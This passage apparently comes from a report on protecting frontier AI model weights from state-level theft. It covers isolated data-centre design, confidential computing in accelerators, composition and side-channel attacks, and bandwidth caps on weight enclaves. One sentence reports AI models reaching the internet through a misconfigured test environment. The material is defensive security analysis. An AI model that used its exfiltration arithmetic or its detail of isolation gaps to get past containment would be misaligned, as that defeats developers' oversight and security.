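They used STPA, a method from safety engineering that begins with the losses an organisation wants to prevent. They first listed the steps in a data centre's work and drew up a generic design. Next they removed every step and feature they considered unnecessary and defined how the remaining parts had to behave. They then refined the design and repeated the process.

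The resulting data centre resembles a factory designed for one purpose, with fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what people may bring in, and as few people on site as possible. It runs intermittently, and its operators accept delays. For example, a developer might deliver a finished model and a batch of scientific problems, let the machines work through them, and collect the answers after a security check.

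Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". For example, a firewall can block many attacks but leaves a connection for attackers to probe, whereas removing the connection eliminates attacks through it. Similarly, a security team can examine software very thoroughly once if it stays fixed, but has to keep rechecking it if it changes.

The six-slide presentation contains no costs, performance figures or test results, so this conclusion rests on the judgement of experienced engineers. The conclusion is most convincing for running a finished model on work that can wait. Researchers who change their code every day couldn't work in such a factory, and its fixed software would make it much harder to develop new training methods.

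A mixed design is probably more practical. The draft standard already limits weight enclaves to approved code and bans interactive programming there, while allowing more freedom elsewhere on the secure network. A developer could run its most valuable models in a small factory-like area and carry out experiments in another secure hall. Fewer racks would then need heavy shielding, and fewer people would need access to the weights. But a custom design makes it harder to convert an existing hall, so the developer has to commit to the design early.

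### From a feasibility study to full-scale sites

Nevo argued in 2025 that no existing facility or plan could make full use of frontier AI while defending it against the most capable states. He proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a government body within NIST), the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy first carry out a feasibility study. They would work out detailed construction requirements, the legal powers needed and how the sites would operate.

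One of the two departments would then fund or build small pilot facilities for running models. These would test individual security measures, train staff and expose design problems before anyone built at full scale. They could also run sensitive models for government customers.

A pilot would be a good place to test shielded racks. The NSA specification is from 1994, when computers produced much less heat, and it requires ventilation to leave the shielding intact. If engineers can't cool modern AI racks under that rule, it is much better to learn that in a small facility.

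Nevo envisages building full-scale sites after successful pilots, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Secure construction would probably be a small part of the cost. Plante Moran puts smaller or more complex SCIFs at over $1,000 per square foot. Even at $1,000, a 200,000-square-foot hall would cost $200 million, or 1 per cent of a $20 billion project. This estimate excludes shielded racks and the extra power and cooling equipment, but it suggests that time may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of secure construction.

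Finishing the pilot before starting the full-scale site would take too long for a 2029 deadline. Estimates for building a single SCIF start at 24 months. If the pilot and the full-scale site each took that long, work that began in January 2027 would finish in January 2031, not counting the feasibility study. Planners could save time by choosing the full-scale site and arranging its power supply while the pilot was under construction. They could leave the details of doors, filters and racks until the pilot had produced results.

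### Official rules and the building boom

The US government has begun to write security guidance for AI data centres, but the guidance doesn't yet cover the buildings. NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The draft covers the computing environment, including storage, networks and access. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate initiative. The guidance is voluntary for private companies.

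The rules for SCIFs, set out in ICD 705, may also change. In early 2025, Area Development expected the directive's first update since 2010, with more protection against stray signals. Thiergart and colleagues still cited the 2010 directive in March 2026, and they think SL5 may need an updated version with additions for AI data centres. A developer that builds to the current minimum could therefore have to retrofit its building later.

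Waiting for final rules is also risky, because permission, design and construction take 18 to 24 months. A building that a developer starts planning in December 2026 will open between June and December 2028, which is when the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach the top security level. The data halls being designed now are likely to hold some of the models that need that level.

Companies are also deciding how to divide their computing power between sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links several data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train a model across them, which avoids the space, power and cooling limits of a single site. But the SL5 draft requires each weight enclave to fit in one building. A company with many medium-sized sites might own enough chips in total but have no single building where it could train its best model under SL5. Making the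 existing buildings more secure wouldn't solve this problem, and a larger site would need more land and a bigger power connection.

A developer that isn't ready to build a full SL5 facility can prepare part of a new site. It could keep a wide strip of land clear around one hall, give the hall its own power feed, and route the rest of the building's pipes around it. It could also use vetted builders and install the floor and ceiling shielding before the hall fills with equipment. The special doors, filters and racks could come later if the design leaves room for them.

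## Security features inside AI chips

A guarded, shielded building keeps strangers away from the computers, but it does much less to stop an employee or an intruder who breaks in through software. Either could try to steal the weights while a model is running. A developer can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but in practice a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, so a readable copy exists somewhere for as long as the model runs.

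AI chips, or accelerators, do the calculations, but each one plugs into an ordinary computer called the host. The host's main processor loads the model, sends commands and manages memory. On a conventional system, anyone who controls the host's operating system can usually read the accelerator's memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. The accelerator receives the model's weights encrypted, decrypts them only in memory that the host can't read, and encrypts its results before the host collects them.

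### What the chip needs

The SL5 draft standard requires accelerators that handle protected models to have several features that depend on each other. These start with an identity key, a unique secret that the chip maker burns into each chip during manufacturing, for example with electronic fuses. The chip uses this key to prove that it is genuine and stores its keys in a protected area that the host can't read.

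The next feature is verified start-up. Each time the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. It rejects any other firmware, even if an attacker fully controls the host. Thiergart and colleagues consider this essential because firmware implements the other protections, so an attacker who could replace it could switch them off.

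The chip also records what it loaded at start-up and signs the record with a protected key. This process, called attestation, lets a developer check remotely, before sending any weights, that it is dealing with a real accelerator running approved firmware. Attestation can't show that the approved firmware is free of bugs.

Memory isolation prevents the host from accessing memory that holds decrypted weights. The draft requires that the accelerator control this setting and that the host be unable to override it.

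A large model runs on many accelerators, which constantly exchange data that an attacker could intercept. The accelerators therefore have to encrypt the links between them and verify each other's identity without relying on the host.

The last feature is tamper protection. The weights are unencrypted inside the computing cores and the accelerator's memory during a calculation, so an attacker with physical access might open the chip and probe it. Sensors can detect this, and the chip can then erase its secrets. Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of mechanism to each organisation.

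### One set of weights, from arrival to use

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, describe a working prototype from Huawei's research centre in Zurich and the university ETH Zurich. They added confidential computing to an existing Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910A, in a way that works even if an attacker controls the whole host. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, a later version of the same work, explain the process, which runs roughly as follows:

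1. The accelerator starts up and checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware.
2. The developer and the accelerator agree on a secret key. Their messages pass through the host, but they use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties settle on a key that an eavesdropper can't work out. The accelerator also sends its signed firmware version, and the developer stops if the version is wrong.
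3. The developer encrypts the weights and the model's programs with this key. The host copies them into the accelerator's memory but can't read them.
4. A user encrypts a prompt with a different key and sends it by the same route.
5. The host sends the command to run the model. Before doing anything else, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the memory that holds the weights, the prompt and the working space.
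6. The accelerator checks the programs, and the order in which it will run them, against signed records.
7. It decrypts the weights and the prompt.
8. It runs the model and encrypts the answer with the user's key.
9. It erases the prompt and reopens that part of the memory, so that the host can collect the encrypted answer and deliver the next prompt. The weights stay locked.
10. At the end of the session it erases the weights, and only then gives the host access to that memory again.

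The accelerator must lock the memory before it decrypts the weights, because otherwise the host could copy them in between. The draft standard likewise requires the accelerator to block the host's access before decrypting incoming data, and to finish encrypting before restoring that access.

Step 6 deals with what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. Running a model takes many small programs, such as ones that multiply matrices or copy data. Even if each program is harmless and properly approved, a compromised host could insert an extra copying step that moves weights to an area of memory it can read. Checking each program separately wouldn't catch this, so the accelerator has to check the whole sequence.

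The protection slows models only slightly. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, it slowed a language model with 8 billion parameters by 0.028 per cent and a much smaller one, GPT-Neo, by 0.91 per cent. The slowdown reached 16 per cent with very short inputs, and GPT-Neo took 50 to 71 per cent longer to load, although a developer loads a model only once per session. The protection slowed the training of a small language model by 0.16 per cent. The American chip maker NVIDIA reports that its version of confidential computing runs models at up to 98 per cent of normal speed. That is a vendor's best case, but it also suggests that performance is no longer the main obstacle.

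The prototype has no defence against side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or power use. The weights also stay decrypted in the accelerator's memory for the whole session. The design therefore protects well against a hacked host but much less well against a skilled attacker who has physical access to the chip.

### What has to be in the design at tapeout

Tapeout is when a chip's final design goes to the factory. The factory turns the design into masks, which work like stencils for the layers of circuitry, and every chip it makes from those masks has the same circuits. New firmware can change how a chip uses its circuits but can't add new ones.

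| Feature | What the silicon must contain | What new firmware can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Fuses and a protected key store | The temporary keys that the chip derives from it |
| Verified start-up | Permanent start-up code that checks signatures | The signed firmware that loads afterwards |
| Attestation | A protected record of what the chip loaded | What the signed report includes |
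| Memory isolation | Memory controls that the host can't override | Which areas the chip locks, and when |
| Encrypted links | Encryption circuits as fast as the links | When the chips change keys |
| Tamper protection | Sensors and a way to erase secrets | How the chip responds to an alarm |

Ascend-CC's designers retrofitted a finished chip, the Ascend 910A, with about 2,000 lines of code. They could do so because the chip already had the necessary hardware: a fused identity key, a security module, processor cores with encryption instructions, and memory controls that could block the host's access.

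The links between Ascend 910A chips carry 60 gigabytes (480 gigabits) per second, but the prototype's encryption peaks at 6.1 gigabytes per second. Encrypting everything on a busy link would therefore slow it to about a tenth of its normal speed. Dhar and colleagues conclude that splitting a model across several chips would need dedicated encryption hardware, and their design protects models that fit on one chip.

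This is a serious limitation for a frontier developer. The Ascend 910A has 32 gigabytes of memory, so one terabyte of weights would fill 32 chips. Even with 94 gigabytes per chip, the most in Dhar and colleagues' comparison, the weights would need 11 chips, not counting working space.

### Which chips a request could still change

The schedule that works backwards from 2029 assumes 36 months from the first talks with a chip maker to delivery. Public sources provide little basis for a better estimate. Thiergart and colleagues say only that hardware security features take years to develop, and no chip maker appears to have published how long a recent accelerator took to get from architecture to volume delivery.

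NVIDIA's release dates don't show how long its chips take to develop. Signal Integrity Journal quotes the company on its "annual cadence" of new AI supercomputers, but a company with several design teams can release a new chip every year even if each one takes four years to develop. A yearly release only means that a customer who misses one generation has to wait about a year for the next.

The table shows what this means for a request made in December 2026, assuming each year's generation reaches customers mid-year.

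| Assumed time from architecture to volume delivery | Earliest delivery | First generation the request could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | December 2028 | 2029 |
| 36 months | December 2029 | 2030 |
| 48 months | December 2030 | 2031 |

The 2029 schedule requires the chips by July 2028. Chips with new circuits requested now would arrive after that date, even on the shortest of these assumed timelines. It is probably too late to add new circuits to the 2027 and 2028 generations, and it may also be too late for the 2029 generation.

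But a developer can still ask vendors which security circuits the 2028 chips already contain, and then request firmware that makes better use of them. Even firmware changes need the vendor's cooperation, because a properly secured accelerator accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. The developer should request new circuits at the same time, for chips due in 2030.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend writing the security features into purchase contracts as functional requirements. Before accepting a delivery, the developer should test a sample of the chips to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. A developer could learn early which claims it can rely on by running the same tests on current chips.

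### Gaps in the chips on sale

The draft standard identifies several shortcomings in commercial accelerators. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the host's main processor. An attacker who breaks into that area could therefore undermine the accelerator's protection. This dependence also means the developer has to trust a second complicated chip, often from a different manufacturer, and some of the software running on it.

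Vendors' threat models, which set out the attacks a product is meant to resist, also exclude physical attacks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* cites two demonstrated attacks on protected processor areas, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, as evidence that an attacker can extract secrets through side channels or the data connections between chips. A state that had recruited a data centre technician might be able to attempt something similar.

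The draft notes too that current products have no mechanism to prevent composition attacks.

NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin generation closes at least part of the gap. NVIDIA says the chips are in full production and that confidential computing now extends across a full rack. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every data connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 main processors, including NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link between accelerators. This encryption, which Ascend-CC couldn't provide on existing hardware, is probably the most important advance for large models.

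However, rack-wide encryption doesn't make the accelerators independent of the main processors or protect them from someone who opens the chip. A developer should get written answers from NVIDIA on both points before relying on Vera Rubin for SL5. Training a frontier model can also take many racks, so the developer would need equally strong encryption between racks.

Less information is available about other manufacturers' chips. *AI Security Priorities* lists AMD's MI300 accelerators, combined with SEV-SNP, a protection built into AMD's main processors, among the hardware that developers can already use for confidential computing. This combination seems to depend on the host, as Blackwell does. The list also includes Amazon's Trainium chips but not Google's TPUs. TPUs may still have the necessary features, but a developer that trains on them needs the same answers from Google.

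Outsiders have trouble checking the security features inside AI chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to work out how its parts fit together before they could test whether data stayed protected while moving between processor and accelerator. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. A developer placing a large order could ask NVIDIA for the design documents.

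Commercial demand will probably close some of these gaps. Banks and hospitals want assurance that a cloud company's staff can't read their data, and AI developers want to run models on other companies' machines without handing over the weights. Both groups benefit from better isolation, attestation and encrypted links. Far fewer customers need a chip that can resist tampering by a state intelligence agency with a laboratory, so AI developers that want such strong protection may have to ask for it together or pay for it themselves.

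### Restricting what existing chips can run

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a developer could gain some protection without new hardware by limiting its accelerators to a small set of programs that it has verified in advance. These programs would be fused kernels, each combining many small steps, so the host would have fewer opportunities to insert a step of its own. The developer could also check that none of the programs leaks data, alone or in combination.

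Developers can start on this approach immediately because it doesn't depend on vendors' plans. But they have to write and verify the programs themselves, and repeat much of that work whenever the model's design changes. This may be acceptable for a finished model that answers similar requests all day. It is much harder for researchers who train new models or study how a model works internally, and the draft lists as an open question whether such restrictions are feasible for these uses.

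Restricting which programs a chip can run is also only a partial solution. The restriction still has to be enforced, and Blackwell depends on the host to verify code. Verifying a program doesn't protect the chip against physical probing either.

A developer could cover some of these weaknesses with other measures. Guards and a rule that people work in pairs make physical attacks harder, and an isolated network makes the host harder to take over. This is probably the most realistic arrangement for 2028 or 2029, but it relies more on staff vetting, because guards let in insiders who have legitimate physical access. Nevo points out that secure hardware is especially useful against these insiders.

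### A separate module for the weights

The most ambitious route is a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations that use them. Nobody has built one for frontier models. Banks and other organisations already keep encryption keys in tamper-resistant boxes, but those boxes perform fairly simple operations. A weight module would need to contain the computing power of a full AI accelerator.

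*AI Security Priorities* argues that the module's main advantage would be simplicity. Confidential computing on ordinary hardware depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or drivers, and the outside computer could do little more than submit a prompt and receive an answer. A simpler device is also easier to verify mathematically, while verifying a commercial accelerator with billions of transistors is probably impractical.

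In the proposed design, the chip could perform only the operations needed to run a transformer, the type of model behind today's leading systems. The weights would be stored in memory that can be written only once. Fixed pathways would carry data between this memory and a separate working area without letting weights out, and an independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected.

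These restrictions make the module unsuitable for training, which changes the weights constantly. A developer would still need another way to protect a model until it was finished. The specialised hardware could also become obsolete if researchers moved to a different type of model. The module also can't prevent distillation, because people can still learn something about the model from its answers.

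The agenda therefore proposes research into an interface that limits this leakage. The module might return only the most likely next words instead of a full list of probabilities, hide the model's reasoning, add a little random noise, or check for suspicious patterns of questions. Most of these measures also make the model slightly less useful to honest users. Decades of research support the interfaces of existing key-storage devices, but there is no comparable work for AI models.

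### How experts rank the two measures

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, ranks possible projects by importance and cost-effectiveness. Fourteen workshop participants scored the importance of the most promising areas, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and the secure weight module ranked eighth.

| Measure | Importance score | Spread of opinion (standard deviation on a 1 to 5 scale) | Cost-effectiveness score |
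|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Secure weight module | 35.54 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The average spread across all 68 candidates was 0.89, so there was unusually strong agreement about confidential computing and slightly more disagreement than average about the module. RAND's 2024 interviews also found broad support for confidential computing, but the two results aren't fully independent because Nevo had a leading role in both.

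The importance scores are easy to misread because the researchers converted participants' marks of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. An average of 42.73 would result, for example, if four of eleven experts gave a 5 and the other seven gave a 4.

Both measures did badly on cost-effectiveness, and confidential computing had the lowest score of the 20 areas whose full scores the agenda gives. The researchers calculated it as follows:

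cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The formula gives lower scores to projects that are difficult or that many people are already working on, which makes sense for a funder or a small team looking for a neglected problem. By this measure, a website of security resources scored 2.29, roughly a hundred times as much as confidential computing, despite an importance score of only 8.75. But a developer that needs to protect its own weights can't use the website in place of confidential computing. Its decision depends more on importance and lead time, and difficulty is often a reason to start earlier.

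The agenda recommends work on confidential computing that companies can do with existing chips. Microsoft is already working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the cloud systems that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Other proposed projects would create a common attestation format across manufacturers, measure how confidential computing affects performance, and extend protection from running models to training them. The training project matters most for SL5 because SL5 also covers unfinished models.

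Besides the restricted interface and the specialised chip, the agenda proposes specifications for the weight module's tamper resistance against OC5 attackers and rules for managing the device and its keys. The specifications would have to go beyond FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for encryption devices, which wasn't explicitly designed to resist such attackers. Someone must also decide who creates and holds the keys, since in current systems the chip maker does both by default.

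Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against state attackers will take 18 months to four years to develop. Work that began in January 2027 would finish between July 2028 and January 2031, and engineers would still have to combine the result with a high-performance chip. The agenda estimates that the complete module is several years away.

Government help could make these features available sooner. Nevo notes that the United States has kept some anti-tamper technology from industry because of its sensitivity. He proposes that agencies license or release what they can, pay companies to build it into ordinary hardware, and run specialised sites where experts try to break into AI chips. Adapting existing technology would probably be quicker than reinventing it, but chip makers would need access to it before they finalised their next designs.

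## Isolated networks with a cap on outgoing data

Chips that hide the weights from their host can still have flaws, and researchers need to work with weights in ways that a sealed device wouldn't allow. The SL5 draft standard therefore also caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which are so large that copying them out would take a long time. Something as simple as a slow cable can enforce the cap, but a developer has to rebuild much of its training and research around that limit.

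### A network inside a network

Thiergart and colleagues describe an outer network with smaller, stricter ones inside it. The developer uses the outer network to build and train its protected models and run them internally. This network has an air gap, so nothing on it connects to the internet or any other outside system. It can still span several buildings, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Customers can't reach any part of it, so a developer that wants to sell access to a model has to run a copy elsewhere.

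The inner networks are the weight enclaves. An enclave contains only the systems that read protected weights directly. These systems train, fine-tune and run the model, or let researchers study how it works internally. The enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Code and requests enter through a controlled boundary, and the model's answers leave through the same boundary, subject to the cap on outgoing data.

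This division lets research continue at a reasonable speed, because only the steps that need the protected weights have to meet the enclave's strict rules. Inside the enclave, for example, a protected model might write code for an experiment to find a better training method, then send the code across the boundary as text. The experiment runs on the outer network, in a confined environment with few privileges and no access to the weights, and the results go back to the model. People can also use the outer network to test unreviewed code and run less sensitive models.

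Isolation that relies on software settings can fail by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which the company's models reached the internet because of a misconfigured test environment at another company. Physical disconnection is less prone to such mistakes, but the developer still has to check for forgotten connections. RAND recommends running test software inside the protected area to repeatedly try to contact an outside address, so that the security team learns of a gap before an intruder does.

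### The arithmetic of the cap

A simple division gives the time that a full copy takes to leave:

time = size of the weights ÷ maximum outgoing rate

At 1 megabyte a second, two terabytes of weights take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, to leave the network. At 100 kilobytes a second, they take about 231 days.

A thief might not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful content is at least ten times smaller than the weights in memory, and preferably to allow a larger margin. Copying out a file one-tenth the size would take one-tenth of the time. The table applies this tenfold reduction to both rates and to three caps that RAND gave as examples in 2024.

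| Cap | Average rate | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for a copy ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 1,000 kB/s | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 100 kB/s | 231 days | 23 days |
| SL5 example: 50 gigabytes a month | 19 kB/s | 40 months | 4 months |
| SL4 example: 5 per cent of the weights' size a year | 3.2 kB/s | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL3 example: 400 kilobytes an hour | 0.11 kB/s | 571 years | 57 years |

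RAND's examples cover different things at each security level, which is why they seem to get looser as the level rises. The SL3 figure applies to a single server where researchers can run any code they like. The SL4 figure covers all network connections out of a protected area. The SL5 figure covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including drives and paper, and several people have to approve each removal. For a two-terabyte model, the SL5 figure alone would allow six times as much data out as the SL4 figure. But RAND's levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL5 would presumably have to meet both limits.

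Under the draft standard, each developer would choose its own cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Thiergart and colleagues list the exact threshold as an open question. A developer can calculate the cap from the delay it wants. For example, if sending out a 200-gigabyte copy of the model should take at least a year, the cap can be no higher than about 6 kilobytes a second.

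The right delay depends on how quickly the developer would notice an intruder. Advanced attackers often go undetected for years, so a cap that delays an attacker by 23 days is only useful alongside very good monitoring. The draft also recommends monitoring, but treats the hardware cap as the protection that still works when monitoring fails.

### What a model needs to send out

The cap is practical only if the weights are far larger than the output people need, as they are when the output is ordinary text. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bytes a second, so a cap of 100 kilobytes a second could supply 4,000 people reading continuously.

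The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, generating around 133 million exchanges. If the average reply was 2 kilobytes, or about 350 words, the models sent out 266 gigabytes in 11 months. That is an average of about 9 kilobytes a second, less than a tenth of a cap of 100 kilobytes a second. This output would also fit within a cap of 50 gigabytes a month, but it would be nearly three times what RAND's SL4 example allows for a two-terabyte model.

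AI agents produce text much faster than people read it. If each agent writes 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, 250 agents would produce 100 kilobytes a second and use up the whole cap. This is a serious problem for the draft standard because it is mainly meant for developers who use models to do AI research, and they may run very large numbers of them.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two kinds of workaround. The developer can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. It can also shrink the output before it leaves, for example by removing the model's written reasoning, combining results, or extracting only the information needed. If nine-tenths of what the agents write is reasoning, removing it would let 2,500 agents share the cap instead of 250. The protected model could also send out only a high-level plan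 for an experiment, and a less capable model on the outer network could write the code.

These workarounds have drawbacks. People who check a model's work often want to read its reasoning, and they would have to do so inside the enclave, using approved software. A less capable model may also misunderstand the plan or carry it out badly. But these drawbacks seem acceptable for a developer that would otherwise have to choose between a loose cap and far fewer agents.

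The assumption about size could also fail if models shrink. RAND expected frontier models to keep growing, but warned that rate limits may become unworkable if much smaller models gain capabilities that are dangerous to spread. Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer needs other controls if the weights are not substantially larger than the necessary output. A developer should therefore recalculate the cap for each new model.

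### Why a simple device takes years

A developer could probably buy and install a slow cable in a few weeks, but doing so on an existing network would stop much of its work. During training, for instance, the system regularly saves a copy of the weights so that it can resume after a crash. If the storage is outside the enclave, a two-terabyte copy would take 231 days to reach it at 100 kilobytes a second. The storage therefore has to move inside, along with any other system that exchanges large files with the training computers.

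The developer first has to find all of its outgoing data flows. A large company may have hundreds of tools that send logs, measurements or crash reports elsewhere, and the engineers who set them up may have left. In its 2025 report on new security measures, Anthropic wrote that limiting outgoing data had forced it to understand and control how data left its internal systems. This also helped it detect and respond to intrusions.

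Research tools are harder to adapt. RAND points out that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying models' internal workings, don't meet even its SL3 rules because they give users full access to the weights. These tools can also produce enormous amounts of data. Suppose a researcher records the activity in one layer of a model, which produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. The record takes up 20 kilobytes per token, about 5,000 times as much as the text itself. With a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, the researcher could export the record for only five tokens a second.

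RAND gives developers three ways to let staff work with weights at SL3:

- Staff use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
- Staff run any code they like on a server with a tight cap on its output.
- Staff work freely on an isolated computer or network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND considers the isolated room promising for the most flexible research, but expensive and hard to scale up. The SL5 draft is stricter in that it bans interactive programming inside enclaves. Researchers who are used to seeing the result of a code change within seconds would have to submit each change for testing and signing. Developers will need to automate much of that process to keep research moving, and the process has to be good enough to stop a state attacker from slipping in malicious code.

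Even the capped server needs new software. RAND suggests giving approved researchers a monthly quota, perhaps one gigabyte each, with a firm limit on the number of accounts. This requires new tools that send data efficiently and stop researchers from accidentally using up a month's quota.

Running models for other people raises further problems. At SL4, RAND wants every connection between the weights and the outside world to pass through special hardware that accepts only simple requests and can't run arbitrary code. It also suspects that standard cloud services can't provide enough isolation for SL4, although a more specialised one might. A developer that rents its computers would therefore have to negotiate changes with its cloud provider or move elsewhere.

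In the Task Force's six-month window, a developer could install the limiter but probably couldn't rebuild its tools. It makes more sense to start with a high cap and lower it as systems move into the enclave. Each reduction shows which tools still depend on a fast connection, while there is time to fix them. Anthropic has taken roughly this approach.

### Training across several sites

When a developer splits training across several data centres, the cap affects training more than any other activity. In a common arrangement, each site trains on different data and calculates a gradient, which determines how much to change each weight. The sites then combine their gradients so that all continue with the same model. A gradient has one number for every weight, so it can be about as large as the model.

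Conventional training combines gradients after every step, and a long run has many thousands of steps. With a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, sending one two-terabyte gradient would take 231 days. Compression and less frequent exchanges would help, but they would have to reduce the traffic enormously. The draft standard also keeps each enclave within a single facility and bans direct network connections between enclaves. Transfers above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives, with physical safeguards in transit.

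Delivering two terabytes by drive once a day is equivalent to an average of 23 megabytes a second, or 230 times the cap of 100 kilobytes a second. But the sites can then combine their work only once a day. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that one form of reinforcement learning, in which sites exchange gradients daily, might tolerate this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, which may suit daily exchanges because each site can spend much of the day generating attempts. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that training across distant sites may prove infeasible.

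RAND's rules for an isolated network appear to be even stricter. Information should leave only rarely, on devices that hold at most one hundredth of the full weights. For a two-terabyte model, that means no more than 20 gigabytes per device. A daily two-terabyte delivery would break this rule and exceed the monthly allowance of 50 gigabytes many times over. RAND makes an exception for moving finished weights inside a secure weight module, if one can be built.

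The restrictions are much less of a problem for finished models. A developer could deliver a model once to each of several sites and run it there in a separate enclave. Smaller data centres would therefore remain useful, even if the largest training runs had to happen in one place.

A better way to secure long-distance links could change these plans. For links between buildings on the outer network, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic. The devices must meet at least Level 3 of 4 in the US government's FIPS 140-3 standard, and their encryption methods must remain secure for as long as the data is sensitive. Government contractors can obtain devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, but Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether SL5 needs them.

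Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even several devices in series can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states. They invite evidence and say that it may change the requirements. If such links turn out to be secure enough, a later version might allow faster connections between enclaves. Putting two devices in series also makes the link less reliable, because each should block all traffic when it fails, so either failure would cut the link. The draft leaves open how to provide backups.

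A developer can't wait long for these answers, since it chooses its sites and power connections years before training begins. For now, the safer choice is to plan for at least one site big enough for the most sensitive training run. Smaller linked sites would be easier to find, but using them would depend on a more permissive future standard or on training methods that don't yet exist at that scale.

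### The dispute over rate limits

The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about rate limits. Some considered them cheap and very useful, while others considered them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work. RAND doesn't explain each side's reasoning, but its guidance on setting a cap suggests it.

Model weights are large, so a cap on outgoing data slows their theft even if the developer doesn't recognise the attack. This is valuable against attackers with tools that nobody has seen before. Most legitimate uses also don't require anyone to read the full weights. A person who asks a model a question, for example, needs only the answer.

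Nobody knows exactly how much of a model a thief needs, and the amount may fall as researchers learn to make models more compact, so a cap that looks safe today could be too high in a few years. Researchers also have good reasons to look inside models, and their tools were designed for unrestricted access.

People probably disagree partly because they imagine different caps. With a cap of 1 megabyte a second, most people who only exchange text with a model would never notice the limit, but a 200-gigabyte copy could leave in 2.3 days. Under RAND's SL4 example, the same copy would take two years to leave, but a two-terabyte model could send only about 1.6 two-kilobyte replies a second, or around 137,000 a day, which is far too few for a popular public product.

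A cap can allow some internal work while still slowing theft. Assuming two-kilobyte replies, traffic from Anthropic's feedback platforms averaged about 9 kilobytes a second. A cap of 20 kilobytes a second would carry that traffic with some room for busy periods, and a 200-gigabyte copy would take nearly four months to leave. The supporters seem to be right about a model that mainly exchanges text with staff. The critics are right about research that needs data from inside the model, unless the developer has already moved that research into an enclave. A company that adds a tight cap in a hurry will probably suffer the severe harm the critics expected.

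### What developers have deployed

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, contains the clearest public account of a deployed limit. The company had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. These were among more than 100 security controls that it adopted as a precaution under its safety policy. Most of the measures it highlighted followed established practice elsewhere, but it described this one as more unusual and experimental.

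Anthropic's limits were partly a way to detect attacks. If a system detected unusual bandwidth use, it could block the suspicious traffic. In May 2025, Anthropic had not yet set the limits low enough to make it very difficult for an attacker who had compromised much of its network to remove the weights before being detected, but it expected to do so eventually. It also said that it might one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that the limits were helping it prepare.

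By February 2026 the limits were a standard part of Anthropic's defences. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls for protecting weights. It said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than its 2025 goal. The company also ran automatic tests to confirm, for example, that two machines meant to be isolated from each other could not exchange traffic.

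Neither account claims protection against the attackers the SL5 draft is meant to defend against. In 2025 Anthropic excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders from the threats its new measures had to stop. The February report excluded them again and said defending against them would take more investment in security than the company had yet made.

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Such gaps strengthen the case for a hard cap, which doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem.

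No other leading developer appears to have published an account of a cap on outgoing data comparable to Anthropic's, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed the rate it uses. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether its cap would delay the theft of a two-terabyte model by a day or a year.

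## Vetting staff and guarding against insiders

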